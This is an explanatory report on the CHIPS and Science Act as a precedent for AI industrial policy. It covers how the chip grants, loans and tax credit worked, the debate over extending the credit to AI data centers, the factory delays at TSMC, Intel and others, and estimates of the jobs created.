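# The CHIPS and Science Act as a precedent for AI industrial policy

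## What the Act paid for and how the awards worked

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became United States law in August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for making and researching computer chips and set spending targets for a much larger program of government science. The chip part pays companies to build factories in the United States through grants, loans and a tax credit. This is industrial policy, meaning government action to build up a chosen industry through subsidies, tax relief, purchasing, tariffs or ownership. No other recent American law has tried industrial policy in an advanced technology on this scale, so both supporters and opponents of government support for AI cite the Act. The lessons they can fairly draw depend a good deal on which part of the law they mean, because the grants, the tax credit and the science program worked in very different ways.

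### Why Congress acted

Chips are made in fabs, factories that build microscopic circuits on silicon wafers. American companies lead the world in designing chips, but many own no fab and hire a foundry, a business that makes chips to other companies' designs. By 2022 most of that work was done in Asia. *Semiconductors* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. About three-quarters of chips came from Asian factories, and Taiwan and South Korea dominated the two biggest types, logic chips (which process data) and memory chips. The United States made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale. Leading-edge chips require the newest manufacturing processes and include the processors used for AI.

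The 37% and 10% figures come from a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, which wanted the subsidies. They measure a share, which can fall simply because other countries build faster. Still, the concern about where chips are made did not depend on the exact figures. A war, an earthquake or a trade dispute around Taiwan could cut off supplies that nearly every industry needs, and members of Congress had seen a milder interruption in the global chip shortage that began in 2020. Rebuilding capacity at home was slow and expensive. A new fab costs at least several billion dollars and takes two to five years to bring into operation, and some foreign governments had been subsidizing theirs for decades.

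The idea predates the Biden administration. In remarks published by his office, Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican and one of the law's sponsors, credits two members of the first Trump cabinet, Mike Pompeo and Wilbur Ross, with raising the alarm before the pandemic. In 2020 Cornyn and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a first bill. According to Fox Business' *US lawmakers propose $22.8 billion in aid to semiconductor industry*, the bill offered a 40% tax credit for chipmaking equipment, $10 billion to match state incentives for factories, and $12 billion for research.

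### Appropriation and authorization

Congress usually funds a program in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that permits the program and sets a spending level but provides no money. It then provides the money through an appropriation, a separate law that may come years later or never.

The annual defense act for fiscal 2021 authorized the Commerce Department to subsidize chip factories but provided no money for the subsidies. In April 2021, The Japan Times (2021) reported that the program had become law "but was never funded" and that President Biden was asking for as much as $50 billion. Congress appropriated the money in the 2022 Act, about a year and a half after authorizing the program.

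Of the $52.7 billion, $50 billion went into a fund at the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) puts the share for factories at $39 billion. The other $11 billion was for research and development. Outside the Commerce fund, $2 billion went to the Defense Department, $500 million to work with allied countries and $200 million to training workers. Congress wrote the yearly amounts into the law through fiscal 2026, so the factory program did not need a new appropriation each year.

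Most of the $280 billion that press accounts often give as the Act's size was authorized for science programs at the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and other agencies. Congress still had to appropriate that money each year and could appropriate less. Citing $280 billion as the chip subsidy overstates the chip appropriation about fivefold.

Only part of the $39 billion was available for ordinary grants. Commerce could use up to $6 billion of it to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, because federal budgeting counts a loan at its expected cost to the government rather than its face value. In 2024 Congress directed $3.5 billion of that money to Secure Enclave, a separate program to supply leading-edge chips to the military and intelligence agencies. After that and $770 million in administrative costs and other required deductions, $34.7 billion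 was left for awards, according to GAO.

### From application to payment

Commerce set up a CHIPS Program Office inside one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and called for applications from commercial fabs in February 2023. The 40 projects that won awards came from 103 applications.

Applicants had to name likely customers, disclose security risks, map their supply chains and show how they would hire and train workers. Officials then judged each project on six criteria:

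- its effect on economic and national security
- commercial viability
- the company's financial strength
- technical readiness
- workforce plans, including childcare and parental leave
- broader benefits, such as research spending and work for small suppliers

Officials gave security the most weight when evaluating applications, as the 2021 defense act required. GAO reports that they checked the companies' claims by making site visits, interviewing potential customers, consulting the Defense Department and sometimes hiring outside consultants.

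A company that passed this review signed preliminary terms, a non-binding agreement on the size and conditions of an award. BAE Systems, a defense contractor, signed the first in December 2023. Commerce then checked the proposal more closely, a step called due diligence, and negotiated the final contract. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, received the first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the Act became law. Commerce announced the other 18 companies' awards between November 15, 2024 and January 17, 2025, in the last ten weeks of the Biden administration. The Congressional Research Service quotes one applicant's complaint in 2024 that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected."

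The hardest question was how much to pay. A subsidy is wasted if the company would have built the fab anyway. Economists call the part of an investment that depends on the subsidy its additionality, and Commerce in effect tried to pay for only that part. Officials estimated what a project would earn without an award, counting the federal tax credit, state and local incentives, and risks to profit such as geopolitical trouble. They compared this with the lowest profit at which the company would be willing to invest, and the award was meant to cover the difference. Commerce's guideline was for grants to cover 5% to 15% of a project's capital spending, and for grants and loans together to cover no more than 35%. The actual awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8%, with a median of 14.2%. The project above 35% had a national security purpose and could not claim the tax credit.

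This method's weakness is that companies know their own costs and prospects far better than officials do, and a gloomier forecast earns a larger grant. Commerce responded with upside sharing, which requires a company to pay the government part of any project profits above an agreed threshold. The agreements cover 27 of the 40 projects, generally those with grants above $150 million. The government's median share is 22%. But the median threshold is $7.7 billion in profit, and Commerce has stated that it does not generally expect to collect, because it set the thresholds well above the companies' forecasts. A company therefore pays only if its forecast was far too low.

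GAO based its account on Commerce's documents and interviews with officials, which are good evidence of the procedure the department followed. GAO did not try to determine whether particular fabs would have gone ahead without the money.

After signing a contract, companies pay for construction first, and Commerce reimburses them once they prove that they have reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. If a company misses certain milestones or breaks other terms, Commerce can demand some or all of the money back (a clawback). The 40 projects have a total of 161 milestones, the last due in October 2033. By July 2025, companies had reported reaching 24, and Commerce had paid out $6 billion.

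### Who got the money

By the end of January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, and had agreed to lend two of them a further $5.5 billion. (GAO dates the awards for two of the 40 projects to June 2025.) An extra $275 million for Micron, an American maker of memory chips, brought the grants to $30.9 billion that summer. The five largest recipients of grants in July 2025, by GAO's figures, were these:

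| Company | Projects | Grants ($ million) | Loans ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 6 | 7,865 | none |
| TSMC | 3 | 6,565 | 5,000 |
| Micron | 5 | 6,440 | none |
| Samsung | 4 | 4,745 | none |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | 1,610 | none |

Intel had the largest grant. Reports that add grants and loans together rank TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, first with $11.6 billion, but $5 billion of that is a loan it has to repay. The remaining $500 million in loans went to SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker. Foreign companies were eligible as long as they built in the United States. Together the five companies held $27.2 billion, or 88% of all the grant money. That is roughly what one would expect, since the program's first aim was leading-edge production and very few companies in the world can do it. Projects for leading-edge logic chips took about 59% of the award funding and leading-edge memory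 about 20%. Micron's figure includes the $275 million that Commerce added in June 2025, and Intel's dates from before August 2025, when the Trump administration turned the company's award into a shareholding.

Smaller companies fared less well at the last stage. Twelve that had signed preliminary terms still had no final award on the public record in June 2026. Their proposed awards totaled about $1.6 billion, a modest sum for the program, and nearly half of that was for Wolfspeed. Microchip Technology had been waiting since it signed its preliminary terms in January 2024. Preliminary terms did not commit Commerce to an award, so it broke no contract with these companies, but a tally that counts preliminary terms as awards will be too high.

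### The chip tax credit

For many fabs, the tax credit is worth more than the grants, which drew most of the attention. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, or Section 48D, returns a fixed share of what a company spends on a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment. The rate was originally 25%. According to Thomson Reuters, Congress raised it to 35% in 2025 for property that enters service after the end of that year.

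If a company spends $20 billion on a new fab and all of it qualifies, a 10% grant is worth $2 billion, while the credit is worth $5 billion at the original 25% rate and $7 billion at 35%. A company that gets both the grant and the 35% credit receives $9 billion. The grant, which took two years of applications and negotiation, makes up less than a quarter of that total.

In this example, the rate increase alone is worth $2 billion, as much as the grant. Commerce accounted for the credit when it calculated how much each project needed, and it had signed nearly all the awards before Congress raised the rate. Companies whose fabs open after 2025 therefore receive a credit rate ten percentage points higher than officials would have counted on when they set the grants.

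The two kinds of support also differ in who decides. For a grant, officials choose the project and estimate how much support it needs. For the credit, any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim 35%, even if it would have built the factory anyway. This makes the credit quick and predictable, but it also removes the check on whether a project needs the support. The credit has no overall cap, so its cost depends on how much companies build. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, puts the private investment announced since the Act at more than $825 billion. Companies may not spend all of that, and some of the spending will not qualify. But if half of the announced sum did, the credit would cost about $144 billion at 35%, more than three and a half times the entire factory fund.

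The credit covers only factories on which construction begins by December 31, 2026, though a company that starts in time can finish years later and still claim it. The 2025 tax law raised the rate but did not change this deadline. In November 2025 four House members introduced the *Strengthening Essential Manufacturing and Industrial Investment Act* (2025), which would extend the credit and add materials used in chipmaking. In August 2026 the leaders of the Senate's tax-writing committee, Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, promised to work for an extension. In their statement, the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, they argued that without the credit the United States will find it harder to compete for factories. On November 19 Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced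 a bill to extend it for five years. 박 points out that Samsung and TSMC have their main American plants in the two senators' states, Texas and Arizona. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants a six-year extension, arguing that choosing a site, getting permits and building take so long that a lasting credit attracts more new investment than one that is generous for a short time. OpenAI has also asked for the credit to be broadened.

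Michel (2026) argues in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that letting the credit lapse on schedule is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidizing data centers and the AI buildout.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed an extension, and the Cornyn–Kelly bill had not moved past the Finance Committee. Under current law, the company with the $20 billion fab gets a $7 billion credit if it begins construction in December and no credit if it begins in January.

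## Model, warning or limited case: how the Act is applied to AI

The credit that closes to new projects this month covers chip factories but not AI data centers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants Congress to extend it to those data centers, the production of AI servers and equipment for the electricity grid. Its chief global affairs officer proposed this in an October 27, 2025 letter to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025).

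This is the most direct attempt to use the Act as a model for AI. Other writers have drawn narrower or more hostile lessons from the Act. Several were discussing industrial policy in general and took no position on AI, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to data centers.

### OpenAI's case for extending the credit

Lehane's argument starts with electricity. He writes that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) He wants a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. American factories cannot make the necessary equipment fast enough, and the wait for critical items now often exceeds two years. A few foreign suppliers dominate the market for many of the raw materials. He argues that AI has the same weakness chips had in 2022 and that Washington should use the same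 remedy.

The credit would lower the cost of capital. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and earns its owners $1 billion a year, a return of 10%. With a 35% credit, the owners put up only $6.5 billion, so the same income is a return of about 15%. Some investors who would refuse the project at 10% would accept it at 15%. Lehane expects the change to "de-risk early investment, and unlock private capital."

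He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, such as makers of transformers and cables, but not for data centers. He cited an internal OpenAI analysis, which found that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years. The letter does not explain how OpenAI calculated that figure, and the company would gain a great deal from the policy it supports.

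The White House cannot change a tax credit without Congress. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) noted that Lehane wanted the administration to work with Congress. Congress would now have to renew the credit as well as widen it. The pending bill to add chipmaking materials does not cover data centers, and neither does a second bill, for chip factories in space, that Thomson Reuters described in August 2026. SEMI, a chip industry trade association, has lobbied to add materials and chip design.

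The politics have also become harder for OpenAI. In October, Wu's *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* (2026) linked Congress's interest in Meta's credits to a voter backlash against the AI buildout. A month later, Pomerleau (2026) wrote in *Does the Federal Tax Code Single Out AI for Special Treatment?* that public opinion had turned sharply against AI and data centers.

### A success to repeat only under conditions

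Scissors (2025), who is wary of industrial policy, gives the most favorable independent verdict on the Act. In *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, he calls the Act "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment." His main evidence is that spending on the construction of computer and electronics plants rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the Act's effect from other changes in the chip industry during those years.

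Scissors would expand the chip program modestly, with less money than the first round. For other industries he sets five conditions:

- large and lasting domestic demand
- experienced firms with capital to invest
- enough trained workers
- land rules that do not block construction
- technology that the United States already has

He considers pharmaceuticals a possible candidate. Shipbuilding may not have enough workers, and materials projects may face land restrictions. He also wants the government to decide from the start whether a program will end, because companies that receive aid then have a reason to lobby for more. He argues that supporting four industries can be reasonable, but supporting 40 undermines a market economy.

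Scissors does not discuss subsidies for data centers. Data centers would do fairly well on his list of conditions for industrial policy to work, since demand is strong, the builders are rich and experienced, and the technology is American. But his earlier test is whether an industry needs the policy, and he thinks government should step in when a market is not functioning or is plainly fragile. Advanced chips met that test in 2022 because the United States had no factory for them and relied on Taiwan, which is within reach of Chinese missiles. The market for American data centers is much harder to describe that way.

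Mike Schmidt, who directed the CHIPS Program Office, and Todd Fisher, who was its chief investment officer, use a similar test. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Fisher says an industry should be critical to the country, compromised in a way that will cause pain, and open to change through subsidy. Chips met the last requirement because fabs are highly automated. Their cost disadvantage in America comes mostly from construction rather than operation, so upfront help can make a fab viable without permanent support.

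Schmidt and Fisher disagree slightly about tools. Schmidt would make simple tax credits the default, since officials with discretion can abuse it. Fisher likes credits too, but points out that they spread money evenly and let companies do what they already planned. With grants, his office could insist on another fab or a particular technology. Fisher also doubts that anyone could easily repeat the effort, which depended on recruiting unusually able people from industry and finance. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*, Kim and Khan, who also worked on the program, were more hopeful that it could be a template for American industrial policy.

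In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Cytera (2026) argues that the United States will never make everything it needs and should not ask taxpayers to pay for every layer of the supply chain. He wants it to spend on the bottlenecks in AI computing: memory, which limits how fast AI systems can train and respond; advanced packaging, which stacks and joins several chips so that they work as one; and optical links, which move data between processors with less energy and delay. He praises Commerce's 2026 research awards for following this approach, and he would rely on allies such as Taiwan and Japan for much of the rest.

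Cytera's proposal has the same purpose as the Act but is much smaller. Small and mid-sized companies would get the most money, at points where a modest sum might attract private investors. The proposal would give OpenAI better components to buy but would not help it pay for data centers.

### Doubts about officials and about companies' cash

Pollard and Brown (2026) agree that the country needs more chip factories but object to how the government pursued them. They make this case in *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. One of their arguments, taken from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, is that private investors learn from prices, profits and losses which projects deserve money, while officials who hand out grants have no such guide.

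The other argument is that money is fungible, meaning that a dollar received for one purpose frees a dollar for another. The Act bars companies from spending its grants on stock buybacks, in which a company returns cash to shareholders by buying its own shares, but it does not stop them from using other money for buybacks. Commerce merely invited applicants to promise five years without buybacks. GlobalFoundries made no such promise, received an award of up to $1.5 billion, and in 2026 announced $500 million in buybacks. Pollard and Brown also point to Intel, which laid off 15,000 workers in 2024 despite its large award, and to Republican unease about the government's stake in the company.

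They put the price of the Act at $280 billion, which wrongly counts the science authorizations as chip money. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) makes the same mistake in its report on Lehane's letter. Their two main arguments, about knowledge and fungibility, do not depend on the figure. The knowledge problem applies mainly to grants. A tax credit avoids it for individual projects, although Congress still has to choose the industry. Fungibility affects both grants and tax credits, and reimbursing companies only after they reach a milestone does not solve the problem, because the reimbursement still frees up cash. Whether that matters depends on what the company would have built without the money. If it would not have built the fab, then the grant added a fab to the country, even if the company later paid its shareholders.

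Pollard and Brown take no position on AI subsidies. The clearest free-market application of the Act to AI is still Michel's argument for letting the credit lapse. He regards the credit as already a data center subsidy, even without an extension of the kind OpenAI wants.

### Demands for binding conditions

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded to OpenAI's request on November 18, 2025, in a letter to Kratsios and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published the letter, but she alone signed it, as the committee's senior Democrat. She calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries, but objects to an arrangement in which taxpayers carry the risk while executives and investors keep the gains.

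OpenAI's finances made Warren more suspicious. By her figures, the company lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it took in, and was borrowing heavily to fund its plans. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, had suggested that the government could "backstop" its investments, and then said the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman, the chief executive, denied wanting a bailout. Warren feared OpenAI might become so entangled with the rest of the economy that the government would have to rescue it anyway. She asked the White House whether it had discussed such support and how taxpayers would share in any benefits.

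She conflates two of OpenAI's requests in her letter. She treats the loans and grants that Lehane proposed under the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding industries important to defense, as possible support for OpenAI's data centers. Lehane proposed them for manufacturers and materials suppliers, which would help OpenAI only indirectly. Her concern fits the tax credit better, because the government would have paid 35% of the cost of a data center even if demand for AI then fell short, while the owners would keep the profit if demand boomed.

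Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, sees nothing inherently wrong with industrial policy, but in *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) he lists the terms he would want. Companies would report their energy use, help pay for the grid, share revenue with local communities and return money if promised jobs did not appear. They would also disclose the state and local tax breaks they already receive, which in states such as Texas and Ohio can include decades of reduced property tax.

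The chip grants came with some protections of this sort, including milestones, clawbacks and a share of unexpectedly high profits. Companies could claim the tax credit without negotiating any such terms. OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress on widening the tax credit, the part of the Act that gives the public the least control over what it is paying for.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also draws a lesson from the buyback rules. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* argues that a preference for companies that forgo buybacks was too weak, and that a ban should cover all of a recipient's money for a set period. Pollard and Brown found the same gap in the GlobalFoundries case, although the two organizations agree on little else. The institute would rather have no subsidy at all, and its *Repeal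 Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* proposes ending federal tax breaks for data centers, including the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year.

Schmidt's experience suggests the opposite. In the ChinaTalk interview, he recalls that each legal protection in the chip contracts had a good reason behind it, but that together they slowed the deals badly. He would advise a future team to drop a quarter to half of them at the start. Scissors thinks the Biden administration's workforce diversity provisions made failure more likely, though he thinks their actual effect was minor.

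These positions are easier to combine than they look. Schmidt was complaining about terms that lawyers had to negotiate with each company, such as what happens if a firm is sold or breaks export rules. Congress could avoid those negotiations for a five-year ban on buybacks by writing it into the tax code. Revenue sharing with local communities would be much harder to reduce to a simple rule.

### Chip factories and data centers compared

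Congress subsidized chip factories because companies were mostly building them in Asia, where costs were lower. AI data centers are already going up in the United States, mostly with private money. Even without the credit, OpenAI's Stargate project had six announced sites in October 2025 and plans to invest more than $400 billion over three years. Lehane wrote in his own letter that the company was ahead of schedule in securing its full $500 billion commitment.

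A more recent figure for the whole country comes from *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. It estimates that a 25% tariff on chips would raise the cost of building data centers by 15.6%, and that companies would then move, cancel or delay about 20%, or $450 billion, of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030. This implies total plans of about $2.25 trillion. Companies may not carry out all of them, and a group arguing against tariffs has a reason to make the threatened investment look large.

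If all of that spending qualified, a 35% credit would cost about $790 billion, roughly 20 times the Act's fund for factories. Much of the money would go toward imports. If a 25% tariff adds 15.6% to the total cost, the taxed imports must make up about 62% of it, or $1.4 trillion. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that a 100% tariff on chips and products containing them would add the same $1.4 trillion to the cost of the buildout. Fabs also use a lot of imported machinery, but a finished fab reduces the country's need for foreign chips, while a finished data center increases it.

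CCIA's estimate also allows a rough test of how much investment a subsidy would add. If builders responded to a subsidy as strongly as the association expects them to respond to a tariff, a 35% credit would raise investment by about 45%, or $1 trillion. But the government would also have to pay the credit on the $2.25 trillion that companies were already planning to spend. The credit would cost about $1.14 trillion in total, more than the extra investment it produced. By contrast, when a credit attracts a fab that would otherwise have gone to Taiwan, all of the investment is new, so the government pays 35 cents for each new dollar.

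The calculation is crude, and "private money" also needs qualification. Data centers already get the state tax breaks that Leahey describes and the fast federal write-offs that the AI Now Institute wants to repeal. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that the tax code also subsidizes the debt that finances them. When President Trump put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, he exempted imports for American data centers. This support doesn't make data centers resemble the chip industry of 2022, and if anything it weakens the case for a further subsidy.

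The best reply on OpenAI's side is that data centers can have funding and still not get finished. In 2025 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, described yearslong delays from permits, power line approvals and grid connections. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls AI data centers' power needs unprecedented. Schmidt and Fisher also see chips as a bottleneck. In early 2026 Fisher pointed to daily news of memory shortages and of demand for more chips from TSMC, and he expected chip supply to be the ultimate constraint on AI.

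A credit for data centers would not relieve these shortages. It would increase demand for the same transformers and memory chips, raising prices and lengthening waits in the short run. Over time, the extra demand might persuade manufacturers to expand. Fisher regrets that his office had no way to guarantee demand for the new fabs, but says that the demand now exists.

The rest of Lehane's request makes more sense. A credit for transformer factories would increase the supply of something scarce, and grid equipment is a stronger candidate than data centers under Fisher's test. Congress would not have to use the chip credit for this. Rhodium Group's *Manufacturing Growth and Grid Modernization* studies adding transformers and advanced power cables to Section 45X, a different manufacturing credit. Memory factories already qualify for the chip credit and only need its deadline extended.

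Some of the delay has little to do with money. Lehane's example is a Midwestern power line that took 13 years to complete, and much of his letter concerns permits. Anthropic's proposals also include leasing federal land for data centers and speeding up environmental reviews.

### Two questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about what happened after 2022, including whether the subsidies caused the investment. Scissors credits the Act with setting off the construction boom. Schmidt makes the smaller claim that companies were bound to build many fabs somewhere once AI took off, and that the Act helped bring a good share of them to the United States. If the companies would have built there anyway, the original program is a poor argument for another subsidy, and a credit for data centers already under construction would be even harder to defend.

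The other question is whether the government keeps to its terms. Warren, Leahey and the AI Now Institute want strict conditions, which protect the public only if officials enforce them after paying out the money. Companies also need some assurance, because a fab or a power plant takes years to build and a promise of support is worth less to an investor who expects the next administration to rewrite it.

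## Did the subsidies produce factories and jobs?

Since the Act passed, its two largest grant recipients, TSMC and Intel, have each started production at a new fab in Arizona. TSMC has also moved up the opening of its second Arizona fab and keeps adding more, while Intel has delayed a new site in Ohio by at least five years because it lacks customers.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would build a $12 billion fab in Phoenix, and broke ground in April 2021. In July 2023 it moved the start of mass production from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip plant. It planned to bring experienced workers from Taiwan, and the council representing Arizona's construction unions objected. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two sides settled in December 2023. TSMC agreed to support a training program, and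 the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

The delay was shorter than TSMC had warned. The fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, within the year TSMC had first promised. It makes 4-nanometer chips (the label names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer). The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) puts the fab's yield, the share of chips that work, on a par with TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The agency exists to promote the state, but customers provide evidence too. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). One device can contain several of these chips, so the number does not show how much of Apple's supply comes from Phoenix.

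TSMC's pledges have grown much faster than its output. The total was $65 billion when the company signed preliminary terms in April 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The plan now includes ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, at a ceremony where President Trump put the total at $365 billion. The company corrected him the same day, saying that the $100 billion its chairman had just mentioned was the increase announced in July (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House stood by the $365 billion figure.

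Companies have not yet invested most of this money. TSMC and Intel have together committed about $300 billion to the Phoenix area but had invested less than a quarter of it by the end of 2025, according to *Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 study by Wu and Liu for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.

A fab also takes a long time to reach volume production after its building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production of 3-nanometer chips there until the second half of 2027. Before then, it has to install the machines and adjust them until enough chips work, and customers have to test their designs on the new line. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the machines would start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, and those for the third fab in September 2027. TSMC wants the third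 fab in volume production by the end of the decade and has given no date for the fifth.

### Intel in Arizona and Ohio

Intel announced in March 2021 that it would spend $20 billion on two new Arizona fabs, Fab 52 and Fab 62. Fab 52 began volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and Intel resumed work on Fab 62 in 2026.

Intel's Ohio project has gone much worse. The company first hoped to start production in 2025. In February 2025, three months after Commerce finalized its award, Intel postponed the opening to 2030 and production to 2030 or 2031, citing "broader market demand." That July, it repeated that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. In September, it agreed to make products that work with the AI systems of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Intel was still building in Ohio in June 2026.

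A grant makes a fab cheaper to build but does not bring in orders. TSMC already made chips for most of the companies that wanted AI processors. In December 2025 it was reportedly moving up its second fab from 2028 to 2027, and an executive cited demand for AI. Intel, which had the larger grant, was still looking for customers.

The Commerce Department subsidized more than one company, and the country gained a leading-edge foundry despite Intel's troubles. The economist Pinelopi Goldberg cites those troubles as an example of how hard it is for governments to pick winners, which is a fair point about Intel but less so about the program as a whole.

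### Why projects ran late

These are the dates for the start of production at five of the largest projects:

| Project | Early target | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2026 (plan in October 2025) |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Micron, first New York fab | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |

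The Congressional Research Service traces the delays to four causes: late awards, a shortage of skilled labor, weak customer demand and environmental review.

Several companies had made their plans before Commerce was ready to pay. Samsung announced its Texas fab in November 2021. In December 2023, still without preliminary terms, it pushed full production back to 2025, a date it also missed. Trade publications reported that Samsung was pressing the government to release the money sooner. In January 2024, TSMC delayed its second fab and gave uncertainty about its award as one reason. Both companies were negotiating with Commerce at the time, so they had a motive to blame the government. Demand seems to have mattered at least as much to TSMC, since it later sped up the fab when AI orders grew.

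Micron's delay in New York has more than one explanation. The county government blames shortages of labor and supplies. Micron told local media that it based the new schedule on how long other fabs, including TSMC's, were taking. The project also requires a federal environmental review because it involves filling more than 200 acres of wetlands. Congress exempted many subsidized fabs from such reviews in 2024, but the exemption did not cover Micron's wetlands. Construction began in January 2026, and the company has since faced lawsuits.

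Amkor, which packages chips, moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona, and the plant's opening slipped from 2027 to 2028. One news report partly attributed the move to residents' fears that industrial chemicals would get into the water supply. The city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project.

Congress and the Commerce Department could have shortened the wait for awards and reviews. They could do less about the labor shortage in the short term, and very little about Intel's lack of customers.

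### Would the companies have built anyway?

TSMC chose Arizona 27 months before the Act became law. Intel announced its Arizona fabs 17 months before, and Samsung announced its Texas fab nine months before. Judging by these dates alone, the government seems to have paid companies for decisions they had already made, which would mean that the subsidies produced little investment that would not have happened anyway.

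The usual reply is that the companies expected a subsidy. Federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers when TSMC made its choice, and Cornyn and Warner introduced their bill the following month. The best evidence for this reply is a Brookings study of the share prices of chipmakers with American factories, *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025). The shares jumped relative to the wider market on May 19, 2021, the day after Senator Chuck Schumer filed a forerunner of the Act. They barely moved against it when the Senate passed that bill in June, or when President Biden signed the final law in August 2022. Investors had apparently concluded in May 2021 that some subsidy was coming.

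In July 2021 the head of GlobalFoundries, standing beside Schumer and the Commerce Secretary, announced a $1 billion expansion in Malta, New York, with about 1,000 new jobs. He also announced a second fab there, but six months later local media reported that the company was waiting for Congress to pass the Act before submitting construction plans. This is stronger evidence than the share prices because the company was delaying a specific fab until it knew whether subsidies would be available. However, the company wanted the subsidies, so it had a reason to say the fab depended on them.

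The grants had less to do with TSMC's later pledges. TSMC received no additional grant for its two increases of $100 billion. The first came in the same week of March 2025 that Trump urged Congress to repeal the Act and argued that tariffs gave companies a better reason to build in America. Demand for AI chips was also rising quickly. The chip tax credit may have played a part too, since TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before the deadline to qualify, though having more orders than it could fill could also explain the timing.

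Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the study by Erten and colleagues, suggests that demand and subsidy may both have been necessary. In his account, the 2021 chip shortage forced companies to add capacity somewhere, and the promised subsidy brought it to the United States. This is close to Schmidt's view, and it fits the record better than crediting the Act with all of the boom or none of it. It also implies that the subsidy mattered most for companies that could realistically have built elsewhere.

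### Jobs across the country

Supporters also promoted the Act as a source of jobs. In May 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast 42,000 new jobs in the chip industry itself. Erten and colleagues estimate that the industry gained 15,000 to 16,000.

The study used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in employment in places that a policy affects and subtracts the change in similar places that it does not affect. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the remainder is the policy's effect. The subtraction should remove the influence of the pandemic recovery and of the large climate and infrastructure laws that Congress passed at about the same time.

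Using payroll records up to early 2025, the economists first compared the 149 counties that already had chip facilities with high-tech counties that had none, and found a gain of 110 chip jobs per county. They then compared the 83 counties that had a fab with counties whose chip facilities did other work, such as design, and found a gain of 180 jobs per county. Multiplying each gain by the number of counties gives national totals of about 16,400 and 14,900 jobs.

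The study estimated indirect jobs, in construction and among suppliers, in the same way. Its final version, from June 2026, puts them at 15,000 to 30,000, down from 28,000 to 35,000 in earlier drafts. Most of these jobs are in construction, and many of the estimates for suppliers are too imprecise to rule out zero.

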